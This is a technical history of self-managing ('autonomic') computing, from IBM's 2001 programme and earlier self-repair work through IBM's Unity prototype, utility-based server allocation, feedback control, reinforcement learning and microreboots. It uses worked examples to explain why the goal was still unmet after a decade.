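# Self-managing computing systems, from IBM's 2001 autonomic-computing plan to AI agents, and what the record implies for general AI running infrastructure

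## What self-management means, and what IBM proposed in 2001

A self-managing computing system keeps itself working towards goals that people set, without people handling the details. The idea's best-known name, autonomic computing, dates from 2001, when IBM called on the whole computer industry to build such systems. Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, took the word from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM's researchers came to describe the aim as building systems that are self-configuring, self-healing, self-optimising and self-protecting.

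### A server fails at night

A small web shop might run on four servers, with a database that stores the orders. A program called a load balancer distributes visitors among the servers. At three in the morning, one server stops responding. Without automation, an alarm wakes the operator, the person who keeps the system running. The operator logs in from home, removes the dead server from the load balancer's list, looks for the cause, sets up a replacement and goes back to bed some hours later. A program can also fill the operator's role, and much of the history of self-managing systems concerns how well programs do it.

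A self-healing system would detect the dead server, stop sending customers to it, work out why it died, and repair or replace it. A self-configuring system would set up a blank replacement machine without human help, installing the operating system and the shop's software, assigning passwords and a network address, and getting the load balancer and database to accept it. Meanwhile, three servers are doing the work of four. A self-optimising system would retune them for the heavier load, perhaps by changing how much memory each sets aside for popular pages, or would rent another machine if that cost less than losing impatient customers.

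Self-protecting covers two dangers. An attacker may have crashed the server, and an identical replacement would then crash too. The extra load may also bring down a second server, then a third, which engineers call a cascading failure.

The shop's owner still has to write the policy, which states what the system should do or aim for. A policy can be a rule ("restart any server that misses three checks") or a goal ("pages load within a second"). It can also be a utility function, a formula that scores how good each possible state of the system is, so that software can weigh slow pages against the rent for another machine.

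All four goals rest on the control loop, a repeating cycle in which software monitors a system, analyses the data, plans a change and carries it out. A thermostat does this when it compares the room's temperature with a target and switches the furnace on or off to close the gap. In the web shop, a monitoring program might send each server a test request every ten seconds. After three unanswered requests, it treats the server as failed, picks a remedy and applies it. It then keeps sending requests to check whether the remedy worked.

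Timing makes this difficult. Suppose a new server takes five minutes to start, and the loop orders one at every check until the shop is back to full strength. It will have ordered thirty before the first one is running. In *Autonomic Computing* (2001), IBM's manifesto for the programme, Horn asked how often a loop should act, how much delay it can tolerate between an action and its effect, and how both affect the stability of the whole system.

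Automating system management is attractive partly because human operators make mistakes. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), by Ganek and Corbi of IBM, reports that operator error causes about 40 percent of computer outages. It attributes these errors, rather than to poor training, to systems that are too complex to understand and a job that demands decisions within seconds.

So far, every step in the web shop's night happens through commands. Software, configuration and routing make up the logical infrastructure, which an operator can change from anywhere by typing. Cables, machines, power and buildings make up the physical infrastructure, which someone has to change physically. If the server died because its power supply burned out, the system can move the work elsewhere, but somebody has to open the case to repair the server. If a network cable is severed, software can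 send the traffic over surviving paths (rerouting), but the cable stays cut until a crew joins it.

That last case is the most pointed example in an argument about general AI, meaning an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, whether or not it can act through robots. The online commenter chiamarc (2025) writes that engineers have worked on self-managing systems for more than 25 years and still have little idea how to make them. The commenter concludes that a general AI would not easily run infrastructure either, and asks "what does a GAI do with a cable cut?" Whether the history supports that conclusion depends on what people tried to build, starting well before IBM's attempt, and why it fell short.

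### Self-repair before 2001

The most literal attempt was a computer named STAR, which was running at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in 1969. The laboratory wanted a machine for unmanned flights of ten years or more to the outer planets, where nobody could replace a part. Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues (1971), in *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer*, describe how it caught its own errors. Each number travelled through the machine as a word of 28 data bits and four check bits, which were chosen to make the whole word a multiple of 15. The number 100 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 15, so its check value was 5. A circuit recomputed the remainder as each word passed, and any remainder other than zero meant a fault.

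The test-and-repair processor then took over. It had the computer rerun the last stretch of its program, which corrected any temporary fault. If a unit had failed permanently, the processor cut its power and switched on a spare. Three copies of this processor ran at once and voted on their findings. According to Time's *A Star Is Born*, two could overrule the third and replace it if its findings kept differing.

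The magazine also noted that a rapid series of failures could knock out parts faster than STAR could replace them. The machine was unable to continue once it ran out of spares of any one type. STAR could repair its own hardware because engineers had installed the spare parts before it started, and most computers still "repair" physical damage this way.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra treated recovery as a mathematical problem. He asked whether simple local rules could restore order to a group of cooperating machines after an accident had scrambled their data, when each machine could see only its neighbours and none was in charge. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a system self-stabilising if it always reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order the machines move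 in. He wrote that it had been an open question for more than a year whether any interesting system of this kind could exist, and he gave three examples.

The simplest is a ring. In a ring of four machines, each holds a number from 0 to 3. If machine 1, 2 or 3 has a different number from its left neighbour, it copies the neighbour's number. If machine 0 has the same number as its left neighbour, machine 3, it adds one to its own number, or goes back to 0 if that number is 3. A machine whose condition holds has what Dijkstra called a privilege, and the ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine has a privilege. The privilege could be permission to use something that all four share, such as a communication channel.

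If the ring is scrambled so that the machines hold 2, 0, 3, 1, then machines 1, 2 and 3 all differ from their left neighbours, so all three have a privilege at once. If machine 1 moves first, it copies the 2, giving 2, 2, 3, 1. If machine 2 moves next, it also copies the 2, giving 2, 2, 2, 1. Only machine 3 now has a privilege, and from here on a single privilege travels round the ring forever.

Other starting points and orders of moves take longer but end the same way. The three ordinary machines can hold at most three different numbers, and there are four available, so machine 0 eventually counts up to a number that none of the others has. That number then spreads around the ring and replaces all the others.

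No machine in the ring diagnoses anything or needs to detect that an accident happened. The guarantee applies only to scrambled data and assumes that every machine is present and follows the right rule. It does not cover a machine that has a faulty program or has lost power.

In 1993 Mark Burgess, a researcher in Oslo, began writing Cfengine, a tool that put a related idea into practice for system administrators. An administrator describes in a central file how the organisation's computers should be configured. A small program on each computer, the agent, runs at intervals, compares the machine with the description, corrects any differences, and changes nothing once they match. If the description lets only the owner write to a certain file and somebody opens that file to everyone, the agent restores the restriction on its next run without investigating why the file was open.

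Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, called this property convergence and put it into two equations. Write *q* for any state of the machine, *q₀* for the state that the policy describes, and *Ô* for a repair operation. Then

*Ôq* = *q₀* and *Ôq₀* = *q₀*.

A convergent repair takes a system from any state to the correct one and leaves a correct system unchanged. Programmers often settle for the weaker property of idempotence, *Ô²* = *Ô*, which means that performing an operation twice has the same effect as performing it once. An idempotent operation can still produce the wrong state every time. With convergent operations, an administrator can run the agent repeatedly, and a later run will complete any repair that was interrupted. Cfengine was running on close to a million machines by 2005.

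Cfengine worked on things an administrator can set, such as file permissions and which programs should be running. Burgess separated these from quantities that the outside world controls, such as the number of users logged in or the flow of web requests. Cfengine could learn the usual level of these quantities and flag departures from it, but there was no prescribed level to restore. In the web shop, Cfengine could set up the replacement server but could not work out why the old one had failed.

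Three years before IBM's announcement, Burgess's *Computer Immunology* (1998) called for research on "autonomic system maintenance", using the human body as its model, as IBM later did. Burgess compared computers to people whose doctors were paged every time they felt unwell or needed to get rid of waste. The commercial tools of the day collected alarms and passed them to an administrator, which made more work for people, and he argued that people could not stay that involved in future. He described his own tool as less a robot than a claw, which could grip and fix things but needed something cleverer to decide what to grip.

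### IBM's case

Accounts give two dates in 2001 for Horn's first presentation of IBM's version of the appeal, and he was on the programme for both events. Ganek and Corbi date it to 8 March, in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard. In the autumn, eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* announced a campaign that would open on 15 October with the manifesto and a keynote by Horn at a technology conference in Scottsdale, Arizona. It is unclear how much of the case he had worked out by March, because the words that Ganek and Corbi quote from that speech are the opening lines of the October document.

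Horn named complexity as the industry's main obstacle, ahead of the speed of chips. Over the life of the industry, he wrote, processors had become 10,000 times more powerful, storage had grown 45,000-fold and communication had become a million times faster. Software had grown too, and some operating environments ran to more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. Companies were connecting these systems to each other and to the internet faster than anyone could learn to manage them.

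Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing* (2002) cited a University of California, Berkeley study in which labour cost three to 18 times as much as equipment, depending on the type of system. A third to a half of the total budget went on preventing crashes or recovering from them.

Horn wrote that, by some estimates, supporting a billion internet users would take over 200 million staff, close to the population of the United States, and that the world could have a billion users within ten years. He did not say whose estimates these were or how they were calculated. The figure amounts to one technician for every five users, which makes sense only if the work per user stays as heavy as it was in 2001. It is best read as a warning about what would happen if nothing changed.

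He also argued that no number of administrators could configure these systems well, because the decisions had to be made faster than people could make them. Some servers alone offered hundreds of configuration options, and administrators had only minutes or seconds to choose settings across thousands of servers.

IBM had a commercial interest in self-managing systems. It hoped to sell computing as a utility, as power companies sell electricity, and Horn said the business could not spread until automation brought down running costs.

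Horn used the telephone network as a precedent. Early exchanges needed a person to connect each call by hand. A chart in the manifesto compares the number of operators the United States would have needed without automatic switching with the number it needed with it, and the gap widens to hundreds of thousands of jobs. AT&T introduced automatic switching in the 1920s, which let the network grow without running out of operators. Horn argued that computing had to automate in the same way.

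The comparison holds up, though the real history is less encouraging than his chart. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T took nearly a century to finish automating call switching. Inventors had mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and converted its last local exchange to dialling in 1978. Operators had at one time made up more than half of its workforce. Connecting a call is about as narrow a task as office work offers, but nearly everything else AT&T did had grown up around the operators. The company had to adapt the business and the machinery to each other before the machines could take over, and even then mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that a narrow task can be hard to automate if it interacts with many others. Keeping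 computers running interacts with nearly everything a company does.

IBM proposed moving the complexity into the machines and automating its management. Horn admitted that making systems simpler for people would, paradoxically, mean building more complex ones. He listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system, four of which are the four goals. The others are detailed knowledge of its own parts, awareness of its surroundings, reliance on open standards, and the ability to anticipate what users need while hiding its workings from them.

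Horn wrote that a computing system would heal by calling redundant or underused parts into action, as STAR did. This is more modest than healing in the body, which grows new cells. He did not promise that a system could make new parts or fix a cable.

Horn acknowledged that some of this already existed in 2001. Internet routing ran with little human direction, and mainframes, the large central computers of banks and governments, were available 99.999 percent of the time. He wanted the same at the scale of a whole company and beyond, but he said of managing all the layers of a large system together, "It's not something we currently know how to do."

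David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, preferred systems whose insides engineers could open and understand, rather than ones that hid their workings. He told a Scientific American reporter that he did not want to build another HAL 9000, the film computer that its crew could stop only by pulling the plug. His group built a prototype e-mail server with an undo button. If an administrator deleted someone's mailbox by mistake, the operator could rewind the server, fix the error and replay everything that had happened since.

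### The four goals on paper

The clearest statement of the programme is *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess. For each goal, it compares the state of the art at the time with what autonomic computing promised.

| Goal | Computing in 2003 | With autonomic computing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-configuring | Data centres mix vendors and platforms; installing and connecting systems takes long and invites mistakes | Parts and systems configure themselves from high-level policies, and the rest of the system adjusts |
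| Self-optimising | People set hundreds of tuning parameters by hand, and each release adds more | Parts and systems keep looking for ways to run faster or cheaper |
| Self-healing | Finding the cause of a problem can take a team of programmers weeks | The system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in software and hardware |
| Self-protecting | People detect attacks and cascading failures and recover from them by hand | The system defends itself and uses early warnings to head off wider failures |

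The design had one building block, the autonomic element, which paired an ordinary component, such as a database or a disk, with a manager program that ran a control loop on it. Large systems would consist of many such elements interacting. IBM's engineers spent the next few years trying to build them.

Kephart and Chess worked through an example in which an accounting system installs an upgrade of five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnosis program then analyzes the log files and a map of which modules depend on which, and infers which of the three caused the errors. It sends the evidence to a software developer, so even in this vision a person fixes the module. The table's healing row also lists hardware, but the paper gives no similar example for it. The paper's repair method is to match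 the diagnosis against known software patches, install one and test again, or call a programmer if no patch exists.

They expected to reach self-management in stages. At first, automated functions would only collect information and show it to administrators. Later the software would suggest courses of action for people to consider. As the technology improved and people came to trust it, it would make and carry out lower-level decisions, leaving people with fewer and broader choices. Ganek and Corbi divided the same progression into five levels: basic, managed, predictive, adaptive and autonomic. At the predictive level, the system recommends actions and staff approve them. At the adaptive level, it acts by itself to meet agreed standards of service, and at the autonomic level, business objectives govern everything it does. Both plans assumed that people's trust would grow as the software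 improved.

Kephart and Chess warned above all that self-managing systems, while reducing the number of human errors, would greatly magnify any error people made in stating their goals. Such an error would be hard to trace because a policy acts on the machines only indirectly. An attacker who altered a policy would gain far more leverage than one who broke into an ordinary system. Engineers could not test all this properly beforehand, since it was virtually impossible to build a test system as large and messy as the real one. And when many elements learn and adapt at the same time, each keeps changing the conditions for the others, so there was no guarantee that they would settle down, and researchers had almost no theorems about that problem.

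The two authors believe the challenge can be met "without magic and without fully solving the AI problem", though it will take time and patience. IBM's managers had said much the same. Horn wrote that machine intelligence was not the barrier, and Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who led the server group's part of the programme, told an audience in November 2001, "I don't mean any far out AI project".

The claim matters for chiamarc's argument because, if engineers try to do without general intelligence and fall short, that does not show that a general intelligence would fall short too. But Kephart and Chess offer the claim as a belief, and parts of their paper are hard to reconcile with it. Their elements negotiate contracts and judge whether a stranger is trustworthy, a question on which they see "many unsolved fundamental problems". If someone gives the system a dangerous or impossible goal and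 its other checks fail, it is supposed to fall back on "deep-seated notions of what constitutes acceptable behavior", but Kephart and Chess do not explain how a program would acquire those notions.

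## Building the first prototypes, 2002–2006

IBM opened a research department for autonomic computing in 2002 with about 20 people, and roughly 100 researchers across the company worked on the subject. They had described a building block, the autonomic element, but to build one they had to decide what its manager program would do at each step and in what form people would tell it what they wanted.

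### One fault, step by step

In an autonomic element, a manager program reads a component, called the managed resource, through sensors that supply its logs, events and measurements. It changes the resource through effectors, which are mostly commands and configuration files. The manager's control loop has four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four use a shared store of knowledge that holds the policies and the symptoms of known problems. Engineers abbreviate the design to MAPE-K. Huebscher and McCann (2008) use it in *A survey of Autonomic Computing* to classify research across the field.

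*The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a lecture by the programme's director of strategy, describes how the loop handles a stopped application. In the web shop, this could be the shop software quitting on one of the four servers.

The server first writes a line in its log. Log wording differs from product to product, so an adapter translates the line into a common format that records which component reported the event, which component it affected and what happened. The monitor function picks the "application stopped" event out of the stream and passes it on as a symptom.

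The analyse function then tests the symptom against a policy, which in Telford's lecture has four parts. The scope limits the policy to servers of one type. The precondition is that an application has stopped while a certain service is still running. The business value, used to weigh this policy against others, is 10. The decision is to restart the application. To test the precondition, the manager has to fetch the current state of the service. In the shop, that service could be the database, since restarting the shop software achieves nothing while the database is down.

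If the precondition holds, the plan function selects a one-step plan, and the execute function sends the restart command through an effector. The monitor function keeps reading events, so a second stop would start the loop again.

The manager restarts the software without diagnosing why it quit, so if a bug stops it every night, the manager will restart it every night. IBM did supply a diagnostic tool, which compared log lines with a file of known text patterns, each paired with a solution. Customers could add patterns from their own experience, but the tool could recognise only problems that somebody had already met and written down.

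*An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, by White, Hanson and colleagues, required each element to refuse any request that would break its policies or existing agreements, even if the request came from an element with authority over it.

### Rules, goals and utility functions

White and colleagues sorted policies by how much they leave the system to decide, with rules leaving the least. In their example, a rule raises a program's share of the processor by 5 percent whenever its response time exceeds two seconds. The system only has to measure the response time and carry out the action, so the person who writes the rule must already know that more processor time will fix this kind of slowness. Rules can also conflict with each other. Huebscher and McCann describe a web server and the application server behind it, each with a rule that adds machines when that server slows down. If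 there are too few machines for both, the rules do not determine which server gets them, and people may not notice the conflict until the system is running.

A goal specifies only the condition to reach, such as a response time of at most two seconds. The person who sets it doesn't need to know how the machine works internally, but the system needs a model or a planner that can find actions to achieve it. A goal also divides states into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking the states within either group, so if the system can't reach two seconds, three seconds and thirty count as equally bad.

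*Unity* (Chess, Segal and colleagues) describes a similar gap among the acceptable states. Suppose two applications could both meet their goals with the servers divided in any of several ways. One application serves an automated process that gains nothing from extra speed, and the other serves people waiting at a web page. The owner would want the second application to get the spare capacity, but the two goals don't include that preference.

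A utility function gives every state of the system a number. The system must then predict which state each possible action would lead to and search for the action with the highest score. This is the most demanding approach for the software, and it also requires people to put numbers on things they have never quantified. *The Utility of Utility* (Kephart, 2011) describes a data-centre cooling system whose utility function dropped to zero if any of ten temperature sensors went over the limit. One hot sensor therefore scored the same as ten, though most administrators would much rather have one. Kephart's remedy was to replace the sharp limit with a gradual slope.

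Telford ranked five ways of managing a system, from least to most advanced: fixed code, adjustable parameters, hand-written scripts, rules and goals. Telford put most customers in 2004 still at parameters and scripts.

### How Unity divided its servers

Unity was a prototype data centre at IBM's Watson research laboratory in New York State. Several applications with varying demand shared a fixed pool of servers, each under a contract that set payments and penalties according to the service delivered. Each application had its own application manager, and a program called the resource arbiter divided the servers among the applications. The arbiter had no information about what the applications did. It queried each manager for how well its application would do with every number of servers from zero to *N*.

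In *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues describe how a manager computes its answer. People supply a utility function *U(S, D)*, where *S* is the service level, such as the average response time, and *D* is the demand. This function could come straight from the contract. The manager also needs a performance model, *S(C, R, D)*, which predicts the service level from the demand, the number of servers *R* and the settings *C* that the manager can tune, such as memory sizes.

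With the servers it has at the moment, *Rₜ*, the manager picks the settings that bring the highest value:

best *C* = the *C* that maximises *U(S(C, Rₜ, D), D)*.

To answer the arbiter, it repeats this calculation for every possible number of servers, using a forecast of demand, *D′*, in place of the current figure:

*Û(R)* = the maximum over *C* of *U(S(C, R, D′), D′)*.

This step turns a value for response time into a value for servers. Suppose the contract pays 1,000 for responses within 30 milliseconds and nothing for slower ones. If the model predicts 60 milliseconds with one server and 25 with two, then one server is worth 0 to this application and two are worth 1,000.

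The arbiter then adds up the answers. If *T* is the total number of servers, it chooses the numbers *R₁*, *R₂* and so on that

maximise *Û₁(R₁) + Û₂(R₂) + …*, subject to *R₁ + R₂ + … = T*.

In an invented example, applications A and B share five servers, and each must have at least one. With one, two, three or four servers, A is worth 10, 18, 22 or 24, and B is worth 8, 15, 21 or 26. Demand for A later rises, and its values become 12, 26, 38 and 46.

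| Servers for A and B | Total value at first | Total value after demand for A rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 10 + 26 = 36 | 12 + 26 = 38 |
| 2 and 3 | 18 + 21 = **39** | 26 + 21 = 47 |
| 3 and 2 | 22 + 15 = 37 | 38 + 15 = 53 |
| 4 and 1 | 24 + 8 = 32 | 46 + 8 = **54** |

At first the arbiter gives two servers to A and three to B. After the rise, it moves two of B's servers to A, which increases the total from 47 to 54. Nobody had to write a rule about when to move a server, and neither manager needed any information about the other.

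The arbiter in Unity ignored any loss from such moves, a shortcut that Chess and colleagues acknowledged. In practice a server earns nothing while it finishes its old work and loads new software. If each move in the example reduced the total by 2, moving one server would leave 53 − 2 = 51 and moving two would leave 54 − 4 = 50, so the arbiter would move one server too many.

Size is another difficulty. The arbiter can check four splits one by one, but dividing several kinds of equipment among many applications is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to stay fast as the problem grows.

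### Ten minutes in the life of a data centre

Walsh and colleagues tested the design on three identical servers for 575 seconds. One application imitated an online stock-trading site, and a traffic model changed its demand about every five seconds. The trading application's utility was close to 1,000 when its average response time was short, but fell steeply to zero at around 30 milliseconds. The other application ran long calculations that nobody was waiting for. *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) lists its utility as 0, 200, 300 and 350 for zero, one, two and three servers.

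Demand for trading began low, so the trading site needed only one server and the calculations got the other two. When demand rose, the site's manager reported that the site now needed two servers to achieve a high value, and the arbiter moved one across. Then demand rose so far that even three servers could not keep responses fast enough to earn anything, so the arbiter gave all three to the calculations. When demand fell again, it moved all three back to the trading site.

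The arbiter had worked correctly, because the utility function gave no credit for serving customers slowly, so a slow site and no site both had a value of zero. A stockbroker, however, would be appalled to lose the whole site at the busiest moment of the day. Kephart and Chess had warned about this kind of error in stating goals, and it appeared here in a system with two applications and three machines.

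The experimenters could at least correct such a function while the system ran. Late in the test they moved the steep part of the curve from 30 to 40 milliseconds. The site's manager recalculated, and three servers were then enough to earn something even at the peak.

The run is weak evidence because much of the design went unused. The researchers held the settings *C* constant, so the manager never tuned anything, and the forecaster returned the current demand as its prediction. The performance model was a table that the researchers had measured beforehand, testing each point for 15 minutes and interpolating linearly between points. They wrote that this method would be infeasible for more complex systems, which would have to learn their models while running. They also did not compare the arbiter with a fixed division of the servers, so the test does not show how much shifting servers helped.

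IBM carried the central idea into two products, Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, which assigned servers, and WebSphere Extended Deployment, which ran business applications on them. According to Kephart, the first originally used estimates of how often an application would miss its response-time goal with *n* servers, while the second expressed its needs in processor cycles per second. IBM wanted both to use the value of *n* servers, but had to make the change in stages because the products had different release schedules. *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (Kephart, 2005) shows administrators typing in a target time and an importance for each class of customer, from which the software built the utility curve.

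### A replacement for a lost machine

Unity also tested self-configuration and self-healing. Each new element started with a short description of its job and the address of a registry, a directory of everything running. It used the registry to find the elements whose services it needed, made agreements with them and then listed itself. Chess and colleagues admitted that the system "cheats", because the arbiter decided which elements should exist and started them.

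Self-healing in Unity covered only one kind of element, the policy repository. Unity ran several copies of it on different machines and passed every change to all of them. A program called a sentinel periodically checked that each copy was responding. If one stopped, for example because its software had crashed or its network connection had been severed, the arbiter first assigned its duties to a surviving copy. It then started a replacement on a machine that held no copy and had never hosted a failed one. The replacement loaded the policies from the other copies.

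Like the STAR computer with its spare units, Unity replaced failed elements but did not repair them. The method also assumed that elements fail one at a time. Chess and colleagues noted that it was not robust against a network partition, in which a broken link splits a system into parts that cannot reach each other. Unity could replace a single machine that was cut off, but it was not built to handle a break that divided the system itself.

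### Feedback and learning

An arbiter with a wrong performance model will misallocate resources. Feedback control and reinforcement learning depend less on an accurate model, and IBM researchers tried both.

A feedback controller measures the result of its last action and corrects in proportion to the remaining error:

*new setting = old setting + K × (target − measurement)*.

Whether this works depends on the number *K*, called the gain. Suppose the setting is the number of customers a web server handles at once, and each additional customer raises processor use by half a percentage point. Processor use is at 40 percent, and the target is 60. With a gain of 1, the controller admits 20 more customers and use rises to 50 percent, then to 55 and 57.5 in the next two steps. With a gain of 5, it admits 100 more customers and use rises to 90 percent. The controller then cuts 150 customers, use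 falls to 15 percent, and the swings keep growing. Here each step multiplies the error by 1 − *K*/2, so the loop settles only if *K* is between 0 and 4. Control theory lets engineers work this out before they turn the loop on, which answers part of Horn's question about stability.

Joseph Hellerstein and his IBM colleagues, among them Yixin Diao and Sujay Parekh, applied the method to Apache, a widely used web server. Their controller adjusted two settings, the number of customers served at once and the time an idle connection stays open, to keep processor and memory use at chosen targets. Designing such a controller normally takes an engineer trained in control theory. In 2003 the group reported on software agents that could do the design work. The agents varied the settings, fitted a simple model to the effects, used it to calculate the controller's gains and ran the controller. They automated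 both design and tuning for one program and two of its settings.

Reinforcement learning does without a performance model and learns the value of actions from their results. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2005), in *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, compared it with a queueing model, which uses the mathematics of waiting lines to predict response times. The test took place in the prototype data centre. The learning manager estimated a value *V(D, R)* for having *R* servers when demand is *D*. After each decision it received a payment *r* and found itself with a new demand *D₂* and a new number of servers *R₂*, and it corrected the old estimate by a fraction *α* of the surprise:

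*V(D, R)* becomes *V(D, R) + α [r + γV(D₂, R₂) − V(D, R)]*.

The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later payments count for less than immediate ones. Suppose the old estimate was 20, the payment 12, the next estimate 18, *γ* 0.5 and *α* 0.1. The new experience then gives a value of 12 + 0.5 × 18 = 21, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 20 to 20.1.

Kephart reported that training from random starting values took about 25,000 of these small corrections over 16 hours, on a slide headed "RL Works!" Tesauro and colleagues presented the comparison with the queueing model as a matter of trade-offs.

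Each application had its own learner. A single learner inside the arbiter would have been mathematically guaranteed to settle on good values, but it would have had to learn about every combination of the applications' circumstances. With ten levels of demand per application, two applications make 100 combinations and ten make ten billion. Separate learners avoid this growth but lose the guarantee, which is the problem Kephart and Chess had raised about elements learning at the same time.

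Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, explains why learning is hard in a system that is in use. A learning algorithm improves by trying things out, and a company cannot let its live systems perform badly while it learns. A large database has hundreds of settings, but the algorithm can handle only one or two dozen in reasonable time, and working out which ones matter is also hard.

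In 2006, Tesauro's group found a way to train a learner without its early mistakes affecting the prototype data centre. They used a queueing model to run the data centre, then trained the learner on the records. The resulting policies performed significantly better than the model-based ones that had supplied the data, but people still had to write a reasonable policy first.

### Restarting first

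David Patterson's group at Berkeley, which had built the e-mail server with an undo button, and Armando Fox's group at Stanford took a different approach, called recovery-oriented computing. They accepted that components would always fail and aimed to make recovery fast. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* had called this work a promising start on the problem of restarting systems gracefully.

The case for it rests on a simple formula. If a system runs for an average time *F* before it fails and takes an average time *R* to recover, then

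*availability = F / (F + R)*.

A system that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to recover is available 99.9 percent of the time. Making failures ten times rarer raises this to 99.99 percent, and so does cutting recovery to six minutes. Faster recovery is often easier to achieve, since engineers do not have to find every bug in advance.

Restarting a failed program clears tangled or exhausted memory and returns the program to the state its programmers tested most. It often works even when nobody knows the cause of the fault, but restarting a whole server takes time and loses the work of everyone using it. George Candea, Fox and colleagues therefore developed the microreboot, which restarts only the faulty component of an application while the rest keeps running. They had to build the application to keep important data, such as the contents of a customer's session, in separate stores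 outside the components so that a restart wouldn't erase it.

In 2004, researchers tested microreboots, which restart only the faulty parts of a program, on an internet auction site into which they deliberately introduced faults. Microreboots cured most of the failures that a full restart cured, were about ten times faster, and lost about a tenth as much of the users' work.

Fast restarts also allow a fault detector to be less accurate. In a 2011 talk reviewing the field's first decade, IBM's Kephart said that occasional mistaken reboots are acceptable if rebooting is fast enough. If a microreboot causes a tenth as much disruption as a full restart, a system can carry out nine unnecessary ones for every necessary one and cause no more disruption than a single full restart. Diagnosis, which took IBM's customers weeks and on which the loop's analyse function depended, matters much less when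 the remedy causes almost no disruption.

Restarting does not fix a bug or repair damage to stored data or hardware. If restarting one component did not clear a fault, Candea's recovery program restarted larger parts of the application, then the whole application, then the server software beneath it and finally the operating system. If the fault was still there, the program called a person.

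## Why the goal was still unmet after ten years, 2005–2011

By 2006 IBM had prototypes that could allocate a few servers and replace a failed copy of a program. It had also paid for about 100 years of professors' time, and more than 30 universities taught autonomic computing. Near the end of the field's first decade, people who had built it reviewed its progress.

*Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Dobson, Sterritt, Nixon and Hinchey, 2010) reported many good point solutions, meaning programs that manage one thing well, but called the original vision "unfulfilled". Sterritt (2025), in *Autonomic Systems*, still described the field's record as mostly a feat of engineering and allowed that one might consider it "advanced automation".

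Jeffrey Kephart, still at IBM, gave a keynote on the first decade in June 2011. He counted over 8,000 papers, more than 200 patents and nearly 200 conferences and workshops that invited work on the subject. He sorted about 1,000 of the most cited papers by topic. Few described a prototype of a whole system that combined several of the four goals. Work on benchmarks had mostly stalled, and research on how people would deal with these systems, which had never been common, "became extinct in 2006". Kephart still called the field "alive and well".

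### Parts that did not add up

In IBM's 2001 manifesto, Horn warned that automating the separate parts of a system would not be enough. He wrote that a faster heartbeat would be disastrous if breathing and blood pressure did not adjust with it. Ten years later, Kephart reported good progress on using feedback to control single programs and clusters of machines, but he listed the handling of several feedback loops on the same system as an open problem.

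An invented example shows how two sound loops can defeat each other. Suppose the web shop receives 120 requests a second, spread evenly over its servers, and wants to answer within 50 milliseconds. A server at full speed can handle 100 requests a second. The simplest formula in the mathematics of waiting lines gives the average response time in seconds:

*response time = 1 / (requests a server can handle per second − requests it receives per second)*.

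Two servers at full speed can each handle 100 requests a second. Each receives 60 a second and answers in 1/(100 − 60) of a second, or 25 milliseconds. The owner installs a loop that saves electricity by slowing each processor until it is busy 80 percent of the time. Each server can now handle only 75 requests a second, and the response time rises to 67 milliseconds. That triggers a second loop, which adds a server whenever responses take longer than 50 milliseconds. With three servers, each has less to do, so the power-saving loop slows them all further.

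| Servers | Requests each receives per second | Requests each can handle after slowing | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 75 | 67 ms |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 100 ms |
| 4 | 30 | 37.5 | 133 ms |

The second loop keeps adding servers until no spares are left, and each new one makes the shop slower. Neither loop has a bug, but no single program controls both the speed and the number of servers. Two servers slowed to 80 requests a second would have met the target exactly.

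Conflicts can also arise inside one program. Kephart described a database that must answer queries at a certain rate and make a full backup every 24 hours. Its optimiser calculates that the queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory. Its planner decides that the backup must start now, at high priority, to finish in time. The database has no obvious way to tell whether these decisions conflict, because one is about resources and the other about timing, and it may have made them at different moments.

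Programs that learn separately can keep disrupting each other. For example, two applications might save files to either disk A or disk B, each choosing every minute whichever disk was faster in the previous minute. If both start on A, the double load slows it down, so both move to B. Then B slows down and both move back. If each tossed a coin before moving, they would soon end up on different disks and stay there, but a designer can add the coin toss only after noticing that there are two applications. Kephart wrote in 2005 that giving every element an ordinary learning algorithm and hoping for the best sometimes worked, but that researchers had little idea when. His 2011 talk still listed the problem as one to tackle.

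A performance model goes out of date when the system it describes changes. The researchers who built IBM's Unity prototype spent 15 minutes measuring each point in its performance table. At that rate, a table covering three server counts and ten levels of demand would take seven and a half hours to measure, and it would no longer be accurate if the shop's programmers released a heavier home page that afternoon. Kephart called it a major challenge to relearn such models continually from small amounts of noisy data.

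Diagnosis has the same problem. Diagnostic software can locate a fault by sending test requests along overlapping paths. If a request through servers A and B fails and one through B and C succeeds, A is probably at fault. This method needs a correct map of which parts depend on which, and the map changes whenever somebody moves a program. If the first request now runs through D instead of A and the map is out of date, the software will wrongly identify A as faulty and may restart it. In 2005 researchers were only beginning to learn how to extract these maps automatically.

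Engineers could not find such trouble by testing because, as *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* had conceded, nobody could build a realistic test system. A small one can hide a conflict that appears only on the real system. If the shop's owner tries out both loops on a single test server that receives 80 requests a second, the processor is already busy 80 percent of the time, so the power-saving loop leaves it at full speed. Responses take exactly 50 milliseconds, and the other loop never acts.

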